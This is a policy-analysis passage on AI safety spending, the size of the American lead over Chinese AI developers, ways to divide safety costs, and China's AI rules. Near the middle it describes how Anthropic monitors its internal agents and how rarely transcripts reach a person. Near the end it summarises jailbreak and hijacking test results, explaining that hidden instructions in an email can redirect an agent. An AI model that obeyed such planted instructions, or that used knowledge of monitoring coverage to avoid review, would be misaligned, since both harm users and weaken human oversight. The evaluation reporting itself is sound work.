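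Published research offers another clue to safety spending. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers into safety and other subjects. Safety's share of Anthropic's posts fell steadily, and the author concluded that the company's reputation for safety rests mostly on its work around 2023. But titles are a poor guide to budgets, and the author acknowledges that Anthropic's other teams may simply have started to publish more.

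A 6% share could be enough if a few cheap measures removed most of the danger, so its small size alone doesn't show that the companies spend too little. There are two better reasons to think they do. One is the externality, since a company that bears only part of the damage from its accidents has too weak a motive to prevent them. The other is what Anthropic says about itself. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that the company warned investors that its use of AI in research could make capabilities "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop" matching safety measures. Anthropic also postponed a training run because it wanted a higher standard of safety for the next models than it had reached, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

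That is good evidence that safety work at Anthropic had fallen behind capabilities. It's weaker evidence that a lack of money was the cause, because a company can also close the gap by developing capabilities more slowly. Nobody has published an estimate of how much harm another billion dollars of safety research would prevent, and Anthropic apparently doesn't know.

### A third of the research budget

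Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern AI research, made the best-known proposal for a fixed share with colleagues in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024). They called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI research budgets to safety and related problems. The proposal did not single out American companies, and its co-authors included several leading Chinese researchers, among them Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University.

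The group noted that only an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. They wanted safety funding to be comparable to capabilities funding but did not calculate how much would be enough. The one-third figure is best read as a statement of priorities, which a quarter or a half would have expressed about as well.

A third of OpenAI's research budget for 2025 would have been $6.4 billion, about 250 times the $25 million that Scott Alexander allowed for safety testing, so the low cost of testing is not an argument for the one-third rule.

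Anthropic's July figure allows a rough estimate of how the rule would affect computing power. If 6% of research compute went to safety all year, Anthropic would have to cut compute for its other research by 29% to reach a third by moving chips between teams. To reach a third without cutting anything, it would need 41% more research compute. By the conversion in the previous section, a 29% cut at every American developer would shorten the American lead by roughly one to three and a half months, depending on how much of the lead comes from compute. The loss would not be crippling, but it would matter to someone who thinks every month counts.

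A company could also reach a third by shrinking capability research and selling the computing power this frees. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 4% for other research such as safety, and 19% to serve customers. They would cut capability research to 19%, raise other research to 11%, and use 51% to serve customers. Other research would then make up more than a third of all research. The company would have more to sell in the short run, and the main drawback for it would be slower progress. Larsen and Dean want that slowdown, and they estimate that capping capability research more strictly, at 15%, would delay an explosion of AI capability by a year.

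Requiring companies to devote a set share of their resources to safety gives them a reason to relabel other work as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that no definition will separate safety work from capability work exactly. They would count doubtful cases as capability research and ignore anything that uses little compute. This would make cheating harder but penalise some honest safety work. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that outside auditors check companies' reports of how they use their compute. Without such checks, companies would probably respond to a one-third rule more by renaming jobs and projects than by changing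 their research.

### Scarce chips and scarce people

The companies are shorter of chips and skilled staff than of cash, so cash may be the wrong thing to measure. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had about 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. One company can outbid another for chips, but companies that already hold so much of the supply can't all expand quickly at once. They would have to take much of any new compute for safety from their other work.

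The shortage of people shows in the way Anthropic supervises its own AI agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time. Software checked every action before it happened and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system looked for problems afterwards and picked out roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reached a person. That may be enough if the automated review is good. If it isn't, Anthropic needs more people who can spot problems in long records of an agent's work, and they would take time to train.

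All this shows that money improves safety slowly, but the American companies also have chips and researchers to contribute. Their advantage over Chinese developers is at least as large in compute (about sixteenfold) as in revenue (about tenfold). Someone who thinks companies should contribute according to their ability to pay can therefore accept the objection and ask for chips and staff time instead of money. That would be a greater sacrifice, because a company with $230 billion would hardly notice losing $1 billion but would notice if a tenth of its best researchers stopped improving its products.

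### Who pays in the end

A company can try to pass its safety costs on to customers, but how well this works depends on the kind of cost. Filters that run on every request tend to raise prices, while a one-off test gives a company less reason to charge more per answer.

Who bears the cost also depends on which other developers have to pay. Kommersant reports that OpenAI has cut its prices under pressure from cheaper Chinese models, and The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that the company has told investors it may cut them further. If only American companies had to pay for a safeguard, many customers could switch to a Chinese open-weight model, and the cost would fall mostly on the American companies' shareholders. Customers would bear more of it if every developer had to pay.

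Passing safety costs on to consumers wouldn't necessarily be unfair. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 American consumers were getting $172 billion a year of value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it. They could pay a little more and still be well ahead. The victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack, by contrast, may never have used the model that helped the attacker.

The case for making taxpayers pay is that everyone can use the results of safety research, and that a tester who depends on a company for money has a motive to please it. These are good reasons for public institutions to do some of the testing, but they can do it with the companies' money. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products. Small companies can get the fee for their first application waived.

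### Newcomers

Rules that only rich companies can meet may protect those companies from competition. Tech Trenches makes this complaint about the law that Amodei wants. A company that has just raised $81 billion can afford government tests, an embedded evaluator and a wait of 60 to 90 days before it uses a new model to build the next one. A company trying to reach the frontier would have to meet the same requirements with far less money. In 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of *regulatory capture*, in which a company shapes its industry's rules to suit itself.

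The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real regulatory capture takes years and happens mostly behind closed doors, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public (UA.News reports both views). His reply is less convincing because Anthropic had been promoting a draft bill in Congress that the public learned of only through a leak in October 2026. But a company that benefits from a rule can still be right that the rule is needed.

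Wilson answered the economic part of the complaint in 2024, arguing that tests are too cheap to keep anyone out of the market, but the high cost of training does. This is less true of a company that trains cheaply than of one that spends billions to compete at the frontier. Alexander's $25 million is about three hours of Anthropic's revenue, but more than half of Zhipu's revenue for 2024 and about four times the cost DeepSeek reported for training V3. A compulsory wait is also harder on a newcomer, because an established company can sell its older models in the meantime.

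Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that a good measure should, among other things, cost little if the feared risks turn out to be small, avoid putting careful developers at a systematic disadvantage, and avoid concentrating power in a few companies. Charging fees in proportion to revenue, with free tests for small developers, would partly meet these conditions but would not shorten the wait.

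Excusing small developers from the fee is safer than excusing them from the test, because a small company can build a dangerous model, especially if it copies much of the work from a larger one. A company's ability to pay is relevant to who should pay for testing, but not to whose models need it.

### Three ways to divide a common cost

Ability to pay is one of three principles that philosophers and governments have used to divide a common cost. The other two are *contribution to the risk* (those who create a danger should pay to reduce it) and *benefit received* (those who gain the most should pay the most).

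Frontier AI companies' contribution to the risk is a stronger reason to ask them to pay than their wealth. Few people think a rich insurance company should fund AI safety just because it can afford to. Frontier companies build the most capable systems, usually before anyone else, and make it easier for followers to build similar ones. But while a government can measure carbon dioxide emissions in tonnes, it has no agreed way to divide the risk of an AI catastrophe between, for example, Claude and Qwen.

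Who should pay under the benefit principle depends on whether it refers to the benefits of AI or the benefits of safety. If it refers to the benefits of AI, investors and founders should pay a good deal. The Wall Street Journal puts the wealth of each of Anthropic's seven co-founders at more than $20 billion, though they have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Users should pay too, since they gain so much. If it refers to the benefits of safety, the people most at risk of becoming victims should pay the most, because they have the most to gain from protection.

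The climate treaties combine the first two principles. In the United Nations climate convention of 1992, countries accepted "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Every country had a duty to protect the climate, but developed countries were to take the lead, because they had produced most of the emissions and had more money. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on emissions for developed countries and none for China or India.

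American opponents of that arrangement made much the same argument that opponents of unilateral restraint make about AI. Months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would bind the United States without binding developing countries. The United States never ratified the protocol, and in the following decade China became the world's largest emitter. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, every country agreed to set its own target, but richer countries are still expected to do more.

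There is a respectable precedent for asking the richer side to do more, but its lists of developed and developing countries date from 1992 and are badly out of date. A list of "rich" and "poor" AI developers would be out of date much sooner, since Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 alone. A rule based on a developer's current resources and what its current models can do would stay appropriate for longer.

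The comparison with climate also has a serious weakness. Emissions add up, so a tonne that America avoids offsets a tonne that China emits. But a single badly guarded model could cause a catastrophe, and extra care at Anthropic would not make up for carelessness elsewhere. Economists call this a *weakest-link* problem. In such cases a rich participant may do more good by paying for others' precautions than by adding to its own. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, partly takes this approach by having richer countries pay into a fund that helps poorer ones replace the harmful chemicals.

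### A poor developer with a dangerous model

The difference between the principles is clearest when the developer is poor. In a hypothetical case, a start-up with thirty employees and little money has trained a model cheaply, partly by distillation from Claude, and is about to publish its weights. The model can guide an amateur through producing a dangerous virus. The table compares what this start-up and two richer developers would owe.

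| Developer | Ability to pay | Contribution to the risk | Benefit received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich American company, closed model | Owes a lot | Owes a lot, because it reaches dangerous capabilities first | Owes a lot, because it earns large revenue |
| Rich Chinese company, open-weight model | Owes a lot | Owes a lot if the model is dangerous, because it can't recall it | Owes something, because the model may bring customers to its other businesses |
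| Poor start-up, dangerous open-weight model | Owes little | Owes a lot | Owes little, because it gives the model away |

The start-up should not be allowed to publish an unsafe model just because the company is poor. Ability to pay is a principle for dividing the cost of a precaution, but it doesn't give anyone permission to endanger other people. A driver who can't afford new brakes may deserve help with the bill, but must stay off the road until the car is fixed. Similarly, the start-up must wait until the model is safe before releasing it. Waiting requires no cash, although the start-up may lose its only chance of attracting customers or investors.

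Wealth matters again to the separate question of who should pay to make the model safe. In *Climate Change and the Duties of the Advantaged* (2010), the philosopher Simon Caney suggested that those who cause climate change should pay where they reasonably can, and that the wealthy should cover the rest. Under the same division, every AI developer, whatever its size or nationality, would have to test and secure its dangerous models, and richer companies would help pay for those that could not afford to do so alone. They could help through a levy or by giving away their tests and filters.

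On this view, the American companies should pay more than they do now, and more than small developers or Chinese start-ups. They should not necessarily pay a larger fraction than Alibaba or ByteDance, which are rich and publish powerful open-weight models.

Helping poorer developers has its own problems. If Anthropic paid for the start-up's safety work, it would be subsidising a competitor that had copied its model. Some developers might also neglect safety because they expect a richer company to step in. Filters may not help much, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove filters that run alongside it, so the only reliable precaution might be to withhold the dangerous version. An American company can't force a developer in China to accept money to do that.

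## How far American companies are ahead of Chinese ones

A developer that delays a model for safety uses up part of its lead, so the size of the American lead limits how long American companies can delay without losing it. "Ahead" can mean at least four things: having more capable models, more compute, more users, or industry that gets more out of AI. The United States clearly leads in compute, and it leads by some months in capability. The evidence on use and industry is much thinner, and some of it favours China.

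### Capability in months

To measure a lead in months, researchers take the best Chinese model, find when American models were first equally good, and count the time since then. The result depends on which tests they use and on how close two scores must be to count as equal.

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI, which combines scores on many *benchmarks* (standard sets of test problems) into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, Epoch measured the time since the best American model had last scored no higher than the best Chinese model available that day, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. This lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, just before a Chinese model beat GPT-4, which was then 14 months old. The data end in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet matched OpenAI's o3, released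 that April, so the lag was then more than eight months.

For open-weight models, Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months from January to May 2026. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, but much of the apparent near-halving of China's lag comes from a looser definition of catching up. To see how far chance could move the scores, Epoch recalculated the index many times, each time with a random selection of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag was six months.

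The best open-weight models scored eight points lower on average, and Epoch AI finds that the best models overall have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, eight points is about seven months of progress.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking skills. UK AISI gave each model 70 short tasks and also tested how far it could carry an attack in simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was then four months old. In the simulated networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. UK AISI therefore puts the gap at 4 to 7 months. For open-weight models from January to September 2025, it had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

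This range is not directly comparable with Epoch's average, because the two cover different subjects and measure the lag at different times. UK AISI measured it on the day a new open-weight model came out, whereas Epoch averages over every day, including the long stretches when Chinese developers release nothing new and the lag grows by a day each day.

UK AISI also warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the sudden improvement in hacking skills it had seen in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April. In July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American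 models. In a test on 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the best American models achieved the most serious kind of break-in for an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 for none. But Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, and it completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts.

CAISI had found a longer lag in April, when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 looked as good as American models that were two months old. DeepSeek's technical paper, however, puts V4 "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

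This is partly because developers can prepare for public tests. When CAISI ran a well-known public test of programming, V4 scored 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On a private test that CAISI built, in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI is part of the US government, which presumably wants American models to win. But it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

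In July, Kimi K3 also seemed to have almost closed the gap, judging only by the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to the blogger scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspects that open-weight models look stronger than they are because they cope less well with unfamiliar problems. Clark works for a competitor, but CAISI's private test supports his suspicion.

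### Release dates

All these estimates date a model from its release. That is the right date for studying misuse by the public, because outsiders can't normally use a model before then. But American companies often finish a model months before they release it. According to Amodei, Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026. If a Chinese developer finished and released an equally good model that December, the lag would be six months by release date and ten months by completion date.

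ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to Epoch's estimate of seven, which makes the American lead about nine months. The correction would disappear if Chinese developers held their models back for just as long, but ChinaTalk cites evidence that they tend to rush them out. The two months are still one author's judgement, because companies rarely say when they finished training a model.

The part of the lead that comes from unreleased models matters most if AI systems are starting to improve themselves, since a company can use those models to build the next ones. It matters much less to a customer choosing between Claude and Kimi.

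### Compute

The American lead in compute is larger and less disputed, although published ratios range from 3.5:1 to 16:1. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Avi Parrack, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, says the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, including the chips that run finished models for customers, but that a single leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart.

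Parrack's two ratios can both be right if Chinese compute is concentrated in fewer companies. For example, if the American company has 10% of American AI compute, its Chinese counterpart would need about 26% of China's.

The Institute for Progress's ratio of 16 to 1, which includes rented chips, compares the top companies in each country. This is hard to reconcile with the ratio of 3.5 to 1. If five American companies each had 3.5 times as much compute as the best-equipped Chinese company, together they would have 17.5 times as much as that company, and including any more Chinese companies would lower the ratio. Adding companies together could therefore explain the difference only if the 16 to 1 ratio compared about five American companies with little more than one Chinese company. The two organisations probably disagree about who has which chips.

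The disagreement affects how one explains the capability lag. The Institute for Progress calculates that a sixteenfold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, and it thinks that distillation wins back half of this for China. By the logarithmic formula used earlier to convert costs into time, a 3.5-fold advantage should then produce a lead of

13 × log(3.5) / log(16) ≈ 6 months.

That is close to the lag Epoch observes. If the lower ratio is right, distillation isn't needed to explain why Chinese developers are so close behind, though it would be surprising if they gained nothing from it. Ideas spread in other ways too. Epoch's *Keeping up with the GPTs* mentions a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information.

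Parrack uses the ratio between individual companies to compare how fast they can do research. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast when both sides have equally good models. The speedup is less than proportional partly because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

The national ratio affects how much AI each country can put to work. Parrack estimates that if China spent half its compute on research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left as China for running AI systems. With China's total as one unit and America's as nine, that is (9 − 0.5) / 0.5. If four competing American companies each matched China's research, instead of the country matching it once, the ratio would fall to 14, which is still a very large advantage. Parrack concludes that America's lead of several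 years in compute is a much greater strength than its lead of a few months in capability.

The ratio is much higher for chip makers. An analysis that Anthropic cites puts the total computing power of chips from Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027 (The Decoder, *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*). Those ratios would be 25 to 1 and 50 to 1. The figures suggest that China can't quickly replace American chips with its own, but they don't measure the computing power Chinese developers have, because those developers also use American chips. Anthropic wants stricter export controls, so it has a reason to choose figures that show China depends on American chips.

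### Use of the models

It's hard to count who uses which models, because most companies keep their traffic secret. The most popular public source is OpenRouter, which lets programmers reach hundreds of models from different developers through one account. In *State of AI* (2025), OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz reported that Chinese open-weight models handled an average of about 13% of the text on the platform over a year, with a share as low as about 1% in late 2024 and nearly 30% in some later weeks. These figures predate GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so the share may well be higher now.

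OpenRouter's customers are not typical. Most people who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini do so through the developer's own app, and large companies usually buy access from the developer or a cloud provider. OpenRouter's figures leave out all of this traffic, and therefore most use of American models. They also leave out people who run Chinese open-weight models on their own machines and the hundreds of millions who use chatbots inside China. The programmers who use OpenRouter probably care more about price than most users do.

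The platform also counts text rather than money, so if a company sent a million routine documents through a cheap Chinese model and a few difficult problems to Claude, the Chinese model would account for most of its recorded use. Measuring by revenue gives almost the opposite result, because Chinese AI companies earn much less than OpenAI and Anthropic. But revenue understates the use of models that anyone can download for free.

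Low prices attract users. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that Chinese models cost up to 17 times less than comparable American ones on OpenRouter and similar platforms, according to a Chinese translation of its report in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). UK AISI found a larger difference on hacking tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could both solve reliably. Each task cost $12.50 with Claude and $0.28 with DeepSeek.

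Chinese models have a much smaller price advantage over cheap American models. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of similar ability. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. A customer who only needs that level of ability may save little by switching to a Chinese model. If American companies raised their prices to pay for safety, they would probably lose the most business among customers who use an expensive model for work that a cheap one could do.

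### Application in industry

Many people who study China think it is competing mainly to use AI widely and cheaply. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes the government's "AI Plus" initiative, which aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, scientific research, education and public services. Kyle Chan made the same point in written testimony to a US House committee. On this view, a model seven months behind may be good enough to inspect car parts or schedule deliveries, and the country that puts such models into use first will gain more than the one with the best model.

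The chip shortage pushes Chinese developers in the same direction by forcing them to make their models cheap to run. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is rewriting its software for Huawei's chips. According to Huxiu's translation, the American think tank also found that Chinese models were being used in manufacturing, energy and the car industry.

It's not clear how significant this is. A government plan shows what officials want, and a list of industries doesn't show how much of their work AI does. A fair comparison would require asking companies in both countries the same questions about where they use AI and what difference it has made. Wide use also takes a lot of computing power, which favours the United States, although small open-weight models need much less.

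Even if China leads in industry, this is a weak argument against slower training in the United States. An American factory that hasn't adopted the models of 2026 could still adopt them while OpenAI or Anthropic took longer to train the next ones.

### Talent, electricity and data

Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, thinks Americans exaggerate the Chinese threat because they mistake "resources as useful capabilities". She discusses three resources that people often cite as signs that China is catching up.

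Qian argues that the well-known researchers who have returned from the United States, such as Moonshot's chief executive Yang Zhilin, are exceptions, though others cite them as evidence of Chinese talent. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, and researchers of Chinese origin made up more than a third of the top AI researchers in the United States. Chinese developers also pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for trying out new ideas.

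These are good reasons to doubt that researchers are leaving America in large numbers, but they don't cover researchers who never went there. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025) that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work. China could therefore build a strong research community even if almost everyone who emigrated stayed abroad. Qian acknowledges that DeepSeek shows China can train its own talent. Her conclusion is more likely to hold for the next year or so than for the next decade, since new graduates take time to become leading researchers.

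China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian objects that China has less per person and that industry uses almost two-thirds of it. The per-person comparison isn't very convincing, because a data centre needs enough power at its own site, however many people live in the country. Qian's better argument is that electricity is of little use without chips. As she grants, cheap power helps China run less efficient chips. It could become a real advantage if Huawei made enough of them, but the forecast for 2027 suggests this won't happen soon.

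China's supposed advantage in data rests on its surveillance systems and its closed internet platforms. Qian answers that developers in both countries begin by training on much the same public web pages, only about 1.1% of which are in Chinese. Platforms such as WeChat keep outside developers away from their content, and Chinese companies rarely share data with each other. (Tencent, which owns WeChat, is in a better position than its competitors here.)

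The kind of data that matters has also changed. Qian cites estimates by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, of how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their compute. The share for *pre-training*, in which a model learns from huge amounts of raw text, was expected to fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026. The share for *post-training*, in which the model practises specific skills, was expected to rise from about 5% to 55%. Post-training needs carefully made exercises and examples, and Chinese developers still buy many of these from others. Shares of compute don't directly measure the value of data, but given this shift, a large store of surveillance footage is unlikely to help much with a model like Claude.

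Qian is mostly right about these resources, at least over the months that a slowdown might last. But Chinese models could be catching up for other reasons, and the best evidence against her wider view comes from test results. The strongest is probably UK AISI's finding that the lag has fallen from 6–10 months to 4–7, because the same organisation made both measurements. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence found that the gap on the LiveBench benchmark had shrunk from 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May and 3% by October, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. Lea partly credits growing Chinese expertise, which Qian plays down.

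A 3% difference in scores doesn't mean that China is 3% behind in any broader sense. Scores also can't show how much of an improvement came from expertise and how much from copying. Other rankings give different results, and they change quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. By late November, the best American model on that index had 65 points and the best Chinese model had 47. Part of that gap may be due to tests that Artificial Analysis had recently added, on which Chinese models did slightly worse.

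The most recent evidence suggests that the gap has stopped closing. Tom's Hardware cites Epoch's estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. It also reports that the lag could grow to nine months as chips become harder to rent and American companies make distillation more difficult. The nine-month figure is a forecast based on a few weeks of news, and one strong Chinese release could prove it wrong.

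## What Chinese developers do and pay for safety

Chinese developers also have compulsory costs, although people who worry about the American lead often assume that only American companies pay for safety. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, calls this assumption one of the biggest misunderstandings about AI in the two countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he says that China regulates its AI industry more than the United States or even Europe does. But most of China's rules concern what a chatbot says about politics or how it treats its users, and they do little about bioweapons or loss of control.

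### What the law requires

China's main rules for chatbots took effect in August 2023. If a generative AI service offered to the Chinese public could influence public opinion, which in practice includes any popular chatbot, the company must assess its security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Graylin says the regulator has checked 700 or 800 models. The rules exempt models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad, so a company can keep a dangerous model in its laboratory without the government examining it.

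A February 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks that developers must check for, in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values" (calls to overthrow the state, for example), discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for uses such as medicine. Staff must read a random sample of at least 4,000 items of training data and find at least 96% of them acceptable. The developer must also write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must pass. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a sample of questions it ought to answer. The 5% limit stops developers from passing the test with a chatbot that refuses to discuss China at all.

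Writing a few thousand questions is cheap, but the wait for approval may cost a developer more. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear, and that the process took months. American companies complain about this kind of release delay, though this is one company's experience from the early days of the system, and the company could presumably keep training its next model while it waited.

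Two later sets of rules add to the burden. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata. Rules on human-like services, mainly chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners, took effect in July 2026. A December 2025 draft of these rules would have made companies remind users to take a break after two hours and have a person take over when a user talked about suicide. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were going to disable custom human-like agents as the rules approached, which meant giving up part of a product. Graylin adds that Chinese developers are liable for harm their models cause.

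| Rules | In force since | Main purpose | Effect on catastrophic misuse or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security assessment and registration | August 2023 | Political control, unlawful content, discrimination | Slight, because the required tests concern other things |
| Labelling | September 2025 | Preventing fraud and false information | None directly |
| Human-like services | July 2026 | Preventing emotional dependence and harm to vulnerable users | None directly |

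The 2024 standard does advise developers to watch for more serious dangers, such as AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and models that could help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But it sets no test or pass mark for any of these. In September 2025 the committee behind the standard published a longer document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which discusses weapons and loss of control in more detail but is not binding. A company can therefore meet all its legal duties without finding out whether its model would help an amateur produce a virus.

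Graylin concludes that the US can regulate AI developers too, because regulation of Chinese developers "really hasn't slowed them down that much". The Chinese record counts against the claim that any regulation would make a country lose the AI race, since Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier while registering hundreds of models. It is weaker evidence about stricter rules, because nobody knows how fast these companies would have moved without the regulator, and testing a model's political answers burdens a developer much less than slowing its training would.

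### What developers do voluntarily

Some Chinese companies have promised to do more than the law requires. Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, and MiniMax joined later. Signatories promised to publish a framework stating which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to posing one. Neither company published its framework by the deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, separately promised through an industry alliance to have testers attack their models before release, protect their data and be more open about safety.

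The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote the most detailed Chinese framework with Concordia AI and published it in July 2025. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that no model should cross. When the laboratory tested recent models from several countries, none crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical dangers. This is serious work on catastrophic risk, but the laboratory does not make the Chinese models that most people use, and it can't make Alibaba or Moonshot follow its framework.

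DeepSeek reported some safety tests of its own in a September 2025 *Nature* article about R1. It rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The results were much better when DeepSeek added a filter that checks questions and answers on its own servers.

Chinese developers apparently haven't published an equivalent of Anthropic's estimate that 6% of its research computing power goes to safety, so outsiders can't compare their efforts as a share of resources. They may also be less concerned about losing control of AI because of what they are trying to build. Graylin thinks only one or two Chinese laboratories are trying to build AI that matches people at most mental work, while the others want models good enough for industry. A company that doesn't expect to build something uncontrollable has less reason to prepare for it, although its models may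 become dangerous anyway if it keeps following the leading developers.

### What outside testers found

The American government's testing centre, CAISI, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks in 2025. It found the DeepSeek models far more vulnerable to jailbreaking and hijacking, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Hijacking means hiding instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email, so that it follows them instead of doing its user's task. Agents running on R1-0528 were about 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on the American models.

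R1-0528 was also the most heavily censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. When CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, it found a similar level of censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. So Chinese developers can evidently train a model to avoid subjects when they have a legal reason to. The comparison isn't exact, because avoiding a political topic may be easier than resisting a jailbreak, but it suggests that legal pressure explains part of the difference between what these models refuse and what they allow.

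Testers outside the US government have found similar weaknesses. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used an automated jailbreaking method to put 50 harmful requests to several models. DeepSeek's R1 complied with all 50. Meta's Llama 3.1 complied with 96%, GPT-4o with 86%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 36%, and OpenAI's o1-preview with 26%. Two of the American models were nearly as easy to misuse as the Chinese one, so the developers' nationality doesn't easily explain the results.

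All these models are now old. The July 2026 test of Kimi K3 is more recent but covers only hacking. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write attack code or break into simulated networks. The test does not show how well the American models' safeguards work, because the testers switched them off to see what the models could do. The public versions of those models have the safeguards on. The two institutes published their results on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and four days before the company's deadline for publishing the weights.

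Rankings of whole companies are similarly mixed. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers on their safety practices. In its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Zhipu, DeepSeek, xAI and Meta received a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company received better than a D for its plans to keep control of very powerful AI. The grades depend largely on what companies publish, so they may be unfair to a company that does good safety work but doesn't publish it. Even so, the three leading American companies seem to do more for safety than the Chinese ones, though it isn't clear that xAI and Meta do.

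### Why open weights change the cost

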